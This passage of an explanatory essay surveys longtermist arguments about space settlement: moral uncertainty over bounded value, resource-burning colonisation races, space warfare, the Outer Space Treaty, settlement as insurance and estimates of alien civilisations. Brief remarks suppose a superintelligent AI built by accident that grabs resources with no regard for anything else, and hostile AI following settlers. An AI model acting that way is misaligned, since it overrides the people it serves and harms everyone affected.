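- A cautious option has a 90 percent chance of a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people live wonderful lives, mostly near the Sun. It also has a 5 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 percent chance of extinction.
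- An ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a terrible future.

They divide their confidence equally between three views. The first puts no bounds on value, the second puts both a ceiling and a floor on it, and the third puts a ceiling on it but no floor. On the third view, the worst future is therefore 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. They then try several ways of putting the views on one scale.

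If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on every view, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction. But this method makes the unbounded view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut that influence by a factor of a billion in response, which seems absurd.

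Another method gives every view the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread across possible futures. The two options are then nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more plausible because no view has higher stakes than another overall. But the spread depends on which futures are included, so discovering a larger universe seems likely to cause the same problem.

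Another method is to match the views wherever they seem to agree. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both treat suffering as linear, so suffering should be equally bad on both. Good futures should be equally good on the two views with ceilings. On the resulting scale, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others. The ambitious option scores about 1,667 and the cautious one about 167. This method relies on judgements about which parts of two theories match, and it lets the view with the most at stake dominate.

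Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that linear views should have extra influence when every option is better than extinction. Beckstead and Thomas see a danger in this kind of reasoning. If people apply expected utility theory across moral theories, any confidence in a view that favours reckless gambles will lead them to take those gambles, even if they are almost certain that value has a ceiling.

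Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose replacing the average with a median, or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme scores. Either would stop a theory held with 1 percent confidence from determining the result. With the median, though, very high stakes on a theory that someone thinks is 49 percent likely can also have no effect, which is hard to defend when billions of galaxies are at risk according to that theory.

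### Whether our universe is too small to matter

Bostrom and Ord suggested handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In October 2014, Wei Dai asked whether such a parliament would conclude that the astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about.

He imagined a total utilitarian and an egoist who think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or incomparably more. Both would gain from a bet in which the utilitarian pays the egoist $1 million if the universe is small and receives $100,000 if it is large. The utilitarian accepts such poor odds because money could do vastly more good in the large universe. Delegates could likewise trade votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Our universe appears to be the small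 kind, so the delegates who care most about cosmic resources would already have given up their votes here.

Nobody made this deal, and it is far from clear that people should honour a bargain just because they would once have agreed to it. Dai still seemed to care about the waste. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument, and suggested looking for sources of value much greater than anything our universe could hold.

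If the argument works, it weakens the linear case for speed and the linear case for safety equally. Delegates with a low ceiling would have gained votes in the trade, because they can get nearly everything they want in a small universe. They would care little about distant galaxies, but they would still want humanity to survive.

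## Races to settle space and the resources they burn

Calculations of break-even delays assume that the galaxies will still be available to whoever waits. If several groups want the same galaxies, a group that waits may find them taken, and the groups may use up much of the resources they are competing for by racing to get there first.

### Selection for speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists spreading through mostly empty space between "oases" such as stars. A small craft called a seed lands at an oasis and starts a colony, which grows and later launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land takes possession. Colonists have varied values, each colony chooses its own strategy, and the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest lineages to pull ahead.

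A colony decides how long to stay (s), how far its seeds should fly (x), how fast they should go (v) and how well to protect them (h). The number of seeds that survive the flight is

G = R(s) ÷ (C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)),

where R is the colony's resources after a stay of s, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The frontier advances at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or more.

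At the frontier, each colony leaves an average of exactly one successor (G = 1). Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every 10 years, and that one seed in a thousand survives a flight of 100 light-years at half the speed of light. The colony needs 100 years to build up resources for about a thousand seeds, and the flight takes 200 years, so its descendants advance 100 light-years every 300 years. If every colony in a line waits for one more doubling, each leaves two successors on average, but the line falls another 10 years behind with each generation. After 30 generations it is 300 years behind, and other colonists already own the stars it reaches.

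Frontier colonists also put many resources into making seeds tougher. If a colony must launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive, it would need only a million seeds tough enough to halve the danger per light-year. It would therefore use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compared the result of such a race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use up whatever allows rapid growth, then move on. Those who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they chase the frontier instead of building a lasting civilisation. Most of a star's mass and light may go unused, because extracting them takes too long.

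The race might burn very little of the resources within reach. Planets, asteroids and other solid matter have about a 700th of the mass of the stars. If racers used only the solid matter, slower settlers could still have nearly all the stellar fuel, though they might struggle to find material for their machines. Hanson said that leaving out slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume that the first one does.

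Under fairly general conditions in the model, frontier colonists launch only after growth at home has begun to slow. Until then, staying multiplies their seeds fast enough to justify the wait. Economic growth has tended to speed up over history, so Hanson inferred that people with these values wouldn't leave the solar system until that trend had reversed.

Enforceable property rights could prevent colonists from burning resources in the race, but they would have to be established early. In a mailing-list discussion in March 1998, Hanson explained that the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead of the wave rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would exist only at the borders between competing regions, so the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008),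 he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* wondered whether we should hope that a single power takes control before anyone develops powerful space technology. That would prevent a race, but it would also give one group all the territory and resources.

### What a fast expansion costs

Hanson's selection effect depends on colonists spreading in many short hops. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considered probes that fly straight to distant galaxies, as in his earlier design with Armstrong. Such an expansion has few generations, so evolution has much less time to favour wasteful colonists.

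Sandberg assumed that an advanced civilisation can convert matter entirely into energy. If it turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²).

If a civilisation puts half its mass into probes, they travel at 87 percent of light speed. To reach 99.5 percent, it can put only a tenth of its mass into probes, which makes the fleet four-fifths smaller.

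Dust also limits speed, because a probe breaks apart if a grain hits it with more energy than the probe's chemical bonds can absorb. By Sandberg's formula, a 30-gram probe as strong as diamond could survive a 2.5-microgram grain only below about 13 percent of light speed, while a 10-kilogram probe could survive one at 97 percent. Heavier probes can go faster, but eventually heat and radiation from collisions with gas become a problem, and extra resources add little speed.

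Even a very fast expansion would use relatively few resources. The mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at 96 percent of light speed. Sandberg's figure is a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. He concluded that settlement needn't waste significant resources, but warned that bad ground rules could still cause major waste once the settlers were too far apart to coordinate.

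The exception is a race between groups that have already reached the speed limit. Since they can't go faster, each may launch extra probes as "lottery tickets", hoping one arrives first. Suppose two equal groups compete for galaxies worth 100, and each wins in proportion to what it spends. Each does best by spending 25, so together they use up half the prize. Ten groups would spend 9 each and use up 90. They would all be better off agreeing to spend almost nothing and divide the galaxies equally, but any group could then gain by breaking the agreement and spending more.

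### When waiting wins a race

If two groups start at the same time and know each other's plans, the richer one can take everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places and spends its extra resources on making them faster. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer group, because the richer one can do the same. The poorer group therefore benefits from keeping its plans secret.

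Starting first isn't always an advantage. Waiting d years to raise a probe's speed from v₁ to v₂ gets it to a target at distance L sooner if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light-years, travelling faster by about one billionth of light speed makes up for launching a year later. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving. The richest group would then win, which gives the others a reason to launch early and in secret.

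Stopping to gather resources on the way can also get a group to its target sooner than launching directly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes at 83 percent of light speed to a target 200 light-years away, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 percent of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. The richer group could, however, settle the same stars first.

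These results concern speed alone. A race is more dangerous if a precaution makes settlement safer but lets a rival get ahead. Take the precaution that raises the chance of success from 80 to 85 percent and reduces the value of settlement from 100 to 99. Suppose two groups would divide the galaxies equally if they left together, but either could take them all by leaving first, and a catastrophe would ruin both. If each cares only about its own share, the results are:

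| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Take the precaution** | 42 | 0 |
| **Rush** | 80 | 40 |

Each group does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, each gets 40 instead of the 42 it would get if neither did, and humanity's total is 80 instead of 84.

A group's temptation to rush depends on how well it thinks its rival would use the galaxies. If each group believed the other would use them just as well, neither would gain by rushing. But if a group thinks its rival would produce less than about 90 percent as much value, it does better by rushing even when the rival is willing to wait. People who care about the whole future can therefore race as recklessly as selfish people if they distrust their rivals' values.

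### Whether early claims would last

A head start is worth less if latecomers can seize what the first settlers claimed. Sandberg assumed they can't, because owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, and an invader would have wasted whatever it used in the attack. This threat would not deter an invader that attacked for some reason other than taking the resources.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose analysis Rob Wiblin presented on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that defence would usually win anyway. He imagines a war between equally advanced civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart. The attackers have three main weapons:

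- **Lasers** strike without warning, but the attackers must aim using information that will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives. They could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that keep changing course.
- **Projectiles** at 90 percent of light speed can steer towards their targets. But defenders who saw the launch would have over 250,000 years to prepare, and they need only push each projectile slightly off course.
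- **Invasion ships** must slow down on arrival. A ship that brakes with rockets points its exhaust at the defenders, which makes it easy to see.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than the attacker, and that conquest would usually consume more resources than it gained. Early settlers would then keep their galaxies for as long as they liked. Wiblin thinks this could matter to decisions in the relatively near future. Defensibility also strengthens the incentive to race, because a permanent claim is worth more than a temporary one.

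Some of Millidge's physics is doubtful. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, points out that light beams spread, so his lasers would need far wider apertures than the thousands of kilometres he suggests. The critique's own figure of at least 100 billion kilometres is also wrong for a target a few hundred kilometres across. By the standard formula for beam spread, an infrared beam from Andromeda could hit a target 300 kilometres in radius with an aperture about 100 million kilometres wide, two-thirds of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Emitters around a single star could span that distance, though a sparse array would scatter most of its power outside the target.

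The critique also estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is a large amount of energy. But accelerating it to 90 percent of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker. The critique accepts that defence probably wins.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes equally strong and equally wary opponents. He agrees that an unprepared civilisation could lose most of its industry in a surprise attack. To prepare, defenders would have to give up large fixed structures around stars and spread out into moving habitats. An older book, *Xenology*, describes interstellar attack as requiring fairly little energy. That could be true for a civilisation with a galaxy's energy even if conquest never brought a net gain, so spite or ideology could still cause wars. All these forecasts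 also assume that nobody invents a fundamentally new weapon.

Distance provides most of the protection. Millidge finds attack and defence much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, and people on planets are easy targets. Early claims within the solar system would therefore be much less secure than claims to distant galaxies.

### The race for the solar system

A civilisation would probably have to control a large part of the solar system's resources before it could launch probes to other galaxies. Waiting for faster craft helps little within the solar system, because trips there are short and a faster craft can't save more time than the trip takes. Starting early matters more, since the number of self-replicating machines grows exponentially.

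Forethought treats this as a near-term danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that one resulting challenge is a race to grab resources beyond Earth. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill writes that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could use it to take unowned resources. It might gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from the Sun and come to dominate the others without fighting.

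*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, estimates how much more a late starter would have to invest in a race to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The first mover's collector area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who starts four years late must invest 80 times as much to catch up. If the first mover spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. The first mover might disguise the early work as asteroid mining, but the post estimates only about a 20 percent chance that this would work, and even then not for long.

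Commenters doubted anyone would get such a lead. One argued that every country with self-copying factories would start using them at once, since a year's delay could be decisive. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith hoping to build a modern battery factory. A third suspected that rapid growth on Earth would decide who dominated before anyone needed to go into space. The post's estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm is a personal guess based partly on unpublished calculations.

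The United States already has a large lead in getting to space. In a November 2026 episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is in service. The United States might use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. The rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, attacking them with ground-based lasers or striking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do that but not use it.

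Debris alone probably couldn't stop spacecraft from leaving Earth. In a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome, collisions between satellites create fragments that cause more collisions. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers this likely within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators ignore the rules and clean-up technology doesn't improve much. But even fairly severe accidental cascades would add very little to the cost of launching through the debris. A country that wanted to lock others out would probably have to use weapons.

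The best time for rivals to agree to share space may be before anyone knows who will win. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of taking the whole solar system. If value levels off as resources grow, both should prefer a guaranteed half. Even if value rises in proportion to resources, both gain by not using up resources in a race. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to share. But an early agreement could lock in rules that people would reject after more thought.

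### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bars countries from claiming the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space as their territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones.

The Foresight Institute's *Join the Moon Government* notes that the treaty leaves the exploitation of space resources partly unsettled. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have systems for licensing extraction, according to a 2025 editorial in The Guardian. The 1979 Moon Agreement was an attempt at a more collective approach, but the major space powers didn't adopt it. No global body has clear authority over space resources.

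The United States and its partners have also signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles. The Space Review reports that China and Russia have declined to join and are planning their own lunar research station. Changing the treaty itself would require governments to agree.

The treaty's drafters were thinking about national claims to territory, but a swarm of solar collectors doesn't require any. Its owner could keep legal title to every collector and let the swarm grow until it took most of the Sun's light. The EA Forum post calls this completely legal at present, which is probably too strong, since other countries could argue that taking nearly all the sunlight amounts to appropriation by use. But no court could stop a country that disagreed, and an objection made after the swarm was built would come too late.

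### Whether settlement makes humanity safer

Elon Musk and many others see settlements as insurance, since people elsewhere could survive a catastrophe on Earth. Settlements can protect humanity very well if disasters strike them independently. Suppose humanity's risk of extinction is 1 percent per century, with 0.6 percentage points from disasters that affect only one planet and 0.4 from dangers that could reach every settlement. With a second self-sufficient settlement that faces the same local risk, the chance of losing both to separate disasters is about 0.004 percent. Total risk falls to about 0.4 percent, and further settlements hardly reduce it.

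Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the present period of danger. A settlement on another planet is good insurance against an asteroid, but hostile AI could follow people there. The settlement would also have to become self-sufficient soon. A well-stocked shelter on Earth could protect people from many of the same disasters and would be ready much earlier.

Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlement would create new dangers. The technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and heavily armed rivals would spread through the solar system without a common government. In the example, settlement makes humanity less safe if it adds more than 0.6 percentage points of risk.

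Torres, drawing on Deudney, extends the argument to interstellar settlement. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres predicts that settlers on different planets will evolve into different species, and concludes that colonization could raise the chance of annihilation. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) calls this the problem of intergalactic war. Its title refers to the philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of each other. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

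Torres's case seems weakest at the largest distances. No government could keep order between galaxies, but the same distance makes conquest slow and resource-intensive. Scattered settlements would be very hard to destroy all at once, even if some were at war. Deudney's case is stronger because settlements in the solar system would be within reach of each other's weapons, and people would have to live with that danger before they could spread far enough to escape it.

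That is a reason to agree on rules before the first large settlements. If an unregulated race would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, avoiding it would be worth about five million years of delay at Ord's rate of galaxy loss, provided waiting added no risk of its own.

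## Other civilisations and what human expansion would add

Bostrom's argument counts as lost the full value of every galaxy that humans fail to use, which is right only if the galaxy would otherwise stay empty. The counterfactual value of human expansion is its value minus the value of what would have happened otherwise, such as settlement by aliens.

Suppose that humans would settle N galaxies, each worth 1. Let s be the share of those galaxies that others would take if humans didn't, and let r be the value of a galaxy in their hands compared with ours. Human expansion then adds

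N × (1 − s × r).

For example, suppose humans would settle 1,000 galaxies, other civilisations would otherwise take 640 of them, and their use would be half as good as ours (r = 0.5). Human expansion then adds the value of 1,000 × (1 − 0.64 × 0.5) = 680 human-settled galaxies. It adds 360 if the others would do just as well as humans, 1,000 if their use would be worthless, and 1,640 if they would do as much harm as humans would do good (r = −1).

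Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so estimates of s rely heavily on two facts: that we exist, and that our galaxy seems empty.

### The chance that we are alone

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which seems to conflict with the fact that we have detected none. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that it comes from treating very uncertain factors as if they were known.

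Suppose the average number of civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe is equally likely to be a million or a millionth. The expected number is half a million, but there is about a 50 percent chance that nobody else is there. Sandberg and colleagues replaced the single guesses with ranges that reflect what scientists know, and found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which presents a later and more detailed model, gives their figure as 38 percent. Sandberg adds in a blog summary, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that seeing no sign of other civilisations should make us more confident that life is rare.

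If we are alone, s is zero and Bostrom's count needs no correction. But this estimate draws no special conclusion from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. The two main rules are:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** reason as if you were a random pick from the observers of your kind who actually exist.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. This favours theories on which there are more observers like you.

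If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain one civilisation or a hundred, and each would look the same to its inhabitants, the two outcomes would remain equally likely under the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The self-indication assumption (SIA) would instead make a hundred civilisations a hundred times as likely as one.

### Olson's expanding spheres

Since 2015, Olson has modelled the territories of ambitious civilisations as spheres that appear at random places and grow at a constant speed, like bubbles in boiling water. If an average of m civilisations would have reached any given point by now, the share of space still empty is exp(−m). If m is 2, about 14 percent is empty. The main inputs are the speed of expansion and how often such civilisations appear, and that frequency could be almost anything.

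Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, used a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. He assumed that humanity arrived at a fairly typical time among the civilisations that arise in empty galaxies. If expanding civilisations were very common, empty galaxies would have run out long ago and we would be extraordinarily late. He tested 81 scenarios, combining three arrival times for humanity (average, or one or two standard deviations late), nine expansion speeds and three models of when intelligent life appears, two of which include galaxy-wide extinctions. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation is at least 250 million light-years away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, gives a typical distance of about a billion light-years.

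This method requires a forecast of when life will arise in the distant future, because our arrival can be typical only compared with arrivals still to come. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, avoided this by using SIA. SIA favours a universe with many civilisations like ours, but if too many of them expanded, somebody would already have taken our galaxy. Together these considerations pin the rate of appearance down to about three orders of magnitude, however uncertain one was at the start. The chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth comes out as

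1 − v³,

where v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. That is 88 percent at half the speed of light and 27 percent at nine-tenths.

Even if a complete search of the sky found no sign of other civilisations, the self-indication assumption (SIA) would still imply that civilisations will eventually occupy most of the universe. By Olson's formula, if they expand at half the speed of light, only about 5 percent of the universe would remain empty.

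Olson considers SIA the weakest part of the argument. The standard objection is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher, who is so sure that the universe is full of observers that he keeps betting on it as experimental evidence against it accumulates. SIA is also suspect because it settles so much from the fact of our own existence, with so little astronomy.

SIA also lowers estimates of how fast we could expand. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that it divides the prior probability of each possible speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who thought the practical limit was equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent of light speed should then favour the lower figure by 729 to 1. A null result from a sky survey would partly restore the original estimate of speed. Olson and Ord treat the shift towards lower speeds as a testable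 prediction, so building very fast spacecraft would count against SIA. SIA likewise lowers the chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands, because the universe has room for more civilisations at our stage if few of them go on to fill it.

### Finnveden's estimate of what others would take

In 2019 Lukas Finnveden estimated s. He began with a wide range for the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an intergalactic civilisation. He ruled out values so high that another civilisation would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way already, and weighted the rest by how many civilisations like ours they imply. He then simulated civilisations spreading at 80 percent of light speed from about 100,000 points in space.

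On average, humans arrive first at only 5 percent of the galaxies within their reach. Without human expansion, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64 percent of those galaxies, and the other 36 percent would have stayed empty. Under other assumptions about travel and planet formation, the 64 percent figure ranged from roughly 50 to 80 percent.

The weighting comes from SIA, but Finnveden pointed out that some people who reject SIA should act as if it were true. If civilisations like ours are common, many near-copies of us face the same choice and will make it the same way. Someone who cares about the total outcome and thinks of themselves as choosing for all the copies should give extra weight to the possibility that such civilisations are common. The Center on Long-Term Risk model later led to the same conclusion.

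Losing 95 percent of the reachable galaxies would divide the stakes in Bostrom's argument by 20, a small change compared with the 10²³-fold range in estimates of how many lives the galaxies could support. The 64 percent figure matters more because it changes how survival compares with other goals.

### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from a different question: why have humans appeared so early? They assume that evolution must complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years,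 so nearly all civilisations should arise on planets around these stars in the distant future.

The proposed explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Anyone who finds themselves in an empty galaxy must therefore have arrived before the galaxies filled up. The model has three parameters:

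- **The number of hard steps.** If Earth's history contained e hard steps, the gaps between them, and the time left over at the end, should each average 5.4 billion years divided by e + 1. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies an e of 12.5, and Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n, with a range of 3 to 12.
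- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. This works even if humans never expand, just as an astronaut can estimate a planet's gravity from how high she could jump.
- **The speed of expansion.** By now grabby civilisations should control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would see huge altered regions in the sky. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, and few civilisations have time to see them coming. Since we see nothing, they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

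The model predicts about one grabby civilisation for every million galaxies. Each eventually occupies between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet their first neighbours in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The neighbours eventually fill all the space that humans don't occupy, so s is close to 1.

All three fits have met objections. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea of hard steps, but according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), other researchers have since forcefully challenged it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. Machines that spread without enclosing every star might be very hard to detect, and so might a civilisation lying dormant until the universe cools. In that case we can infer little about speed from the empty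 sky, as Hanson and colleagues accept.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, much of the need for a deadline to explain why humans seem early disappears if we use the same set of planets throughout. Hanson's team estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they compare humans with civilisations on every kind of planet to show that we are early. If we use only the short-lived planets for both comparisons, humans aren't especially early, because star formation is winding down and all such civilisations will appear within about 50 billion years. If we use all planets for both, and long-lived ones can support advanced life, our presence on a short-lived planet is evidence that there were few hard steps.

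This seems a serious problem for the 2021 argument, though it doesn't show that grabby aliens are absent. With middling assumptions, the model gives an 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe under SSA, and less than 0.1 percent under SIA. If planets around small stars are certain to be habitable, neighbours are likely even under SSA. Better data about those planets would help, but most of the disagreement is about whether to use SSA or SIA.

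### What a year's delay costs when there are rivals

An isolated civilisation loses about one part in five billion of its reachable galaxies for each year it waits, because of cosmic expansion. A civilisation with neighbours also loses the galaxies they reach first.

Suppose a rival's frontier would reach Earth A years from now if humans stayed at home. If humans set out today at the same speed, the two frontiers meet after A/2 years. If humans wait d years, they will have travelled for only (A − d)/2 years when they meet the rival. Each year of delay therefore costs half a year of travel. Let M be the time until the meeting when nobody delays. One year's delay then shortens the radius of human territory by 1/(2M), and since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of territory lost is about

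3/(2M).

The table applies this to the middle half of the first-meeting times that Hanson and colleagues report for two versions of their model.

| Version of the model | First meeting | Share lost per year of delay | Break-even delay for one percentage point of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hard steps, half of light speed | 490 million years | 1 in 330 million | 3.3 million years |
| | 2.2 billion years | 1 in 1.5 billion | 15 million years |
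| 12 hard steps, three-quarters of light speed | 190 million years | 1 in 130 million | 1.3 million years |
| | 880 million years | 1 in 590 million | 5.9 million years |
| No rivals | never | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

With rivals, a given delay therefore loses humans roughly 3 to 40 times as large a share of what they could get as it would without them. These figures are probably a little high because they assume every neighbour is as far away as the nearest one. Cosmic expansion adds almost nothing to them, since the galaxies it carries out of reach would already belong to other civilisations.

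In absolute terms, less is lost to delay than in an empty universe. Even with 30 million galaxies at stake and the fastest loss in the table, a year's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, compared with three or four for a civilisation that has the whole region to itself. The share lost is larger only because the total is much smaller.

A rival on one side leaves the other directions open, so both kinds of loss apply. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, derived the volume that each of two colliding civilisations ends up with. Suppose astronomers saw a civilisation just starting to expand 3 billion light-years away. It would have been growing since the light left it. If both sides travel at half the speed of light, then by his formula humans would get about 35 percent of the volume they could otherwise have settled, and would lose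 one part in 2.2 billion of that for each further year of delay. At 90 percent of light speed, they would get only 6 percent and lose one part in 320 million for each year of delay.

Better engines can thus leave the latecomer with less space when both sides have them. In this example, raising the common speed from 80 to 90 percent of light speed reduces humanity's final volume by about 30 percent. Two such rivals at right angles in the sky would completely surround humanity if the common speed were above about 76 percent of light speed.

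None of this justifies haste if it adds noticeable risk. Even at the fastest rate of loss in the table, the expected loss from an extra extinction risk of one in a million per year would be over 100 times the loss of territory.

The territory lost to a rival doesn't go to waste, either. Each galaxy that delay hands to a neighbour costs 1 − r, while each galaxy lost through extinction costs 1 − s × r, because some of those would stay empty. The break-even delays in the table therefore need multiplying by

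(1 − s × r)/(1 − r).

With Finnveden's s of 0.64 and an r of 0.5, this makes them 36 percent longer. If aliens would do as much harm as humans would do good, they become 18 percent shorter. In a full universe, s is 1 and the correction disappears.

### Whether others would use space as well as we would

The simplest reason to expect r to be below 1 is that people judge value by human standards, which human descendants are more likely to share. The civilisations that fill space might also be worse than typical ones. Olson points out that even a species with no wish for territory could accidentally build a superintelligent AI that grabs resources with no regard for anything else. But humans could make the same mistake, so this risk lowers the expected value of both human and alien expansion.

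*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a series of online posts, takes seriously the opposite view, that a human spacefaring civilisation would produce about as much value as any other. It calls this the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis". We know of nothing that suggests humans are better than average, and if careful reflection leads different species towards similar values, r should be close to 1. Someone who expects no such convergence should also worry about our own descendants, whose values will have had a billion years to drift from ours by the time they meet another civilisation.

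The series pairs this with the "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis", the hypothesis that others will claim most resources whether or not humans expand. If both hypotheses hold, preventing human extinction loses much of its long-run value. With s at 0.64 and r at 1, survival is worth 36 percent of what it would be in an empty universe. Making human civilisation 1 percent better would still be worth just as much per galaxy, so the case for improving the quality of the future becomes almost three times as strong relative to the case for survival. This adds to MacAskill's reasons for working on quality.

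Aliens might also use galaxies better than humans would. With s at 0.64, human expansion reduces total value if aliens' use of a galaxy would be more than about 1.6 times as good as humans' use. Likewise, someone who expects human expansion to do more harm than good should still want it if aliens would be more than about 1.6 times as harmful, because humans would keep aliens out of galaxies they would otherwise use.

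The formula leaves out what civilisations do to each other when they meet. War could destroy value on both sides, while trade could let each get more of what it wants than its own galaxies would provide. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk model, these possibilities could change which kind of universe we should plan for. If war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should plan mainly for a universe where humans have no neighbours, since only then would most of the galaxies humans settle be safe.

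## Moral objections to counting unused space as a loss

Some critics deny that leaving the galaxies unused would be a loss, even if nobody else would ever use them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still measures the loss from delay in potential human lives per second, as Bostrom did, but delaying settlement by a second doesn't kill anyone.

Someone can deny that settling space late is a loss and still think extinction would be terrible, so it matters whether an objection defeats Bostrom's claim about delay, his claim about extinction, or both.

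### A loss without a victim

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarians have no duty to create people just because those people would be happy. He thought that every duty arises on somebody's account, so anyone who calls a happy child's birth a moral gain must be able to say "whose happiness has been increased as a result of his being born". The parents may be happier, but that is a side effect. The child isn't happier than before, because the child didn't exist before.

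Narveson imagined a king who promises the people of Fervia that their general happiness will soon rise, and then annexes a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. By the same reasoning, filling galaxies with happy people would benefit nobody. Narveson also compared creating people to making promises. We ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many as possible.

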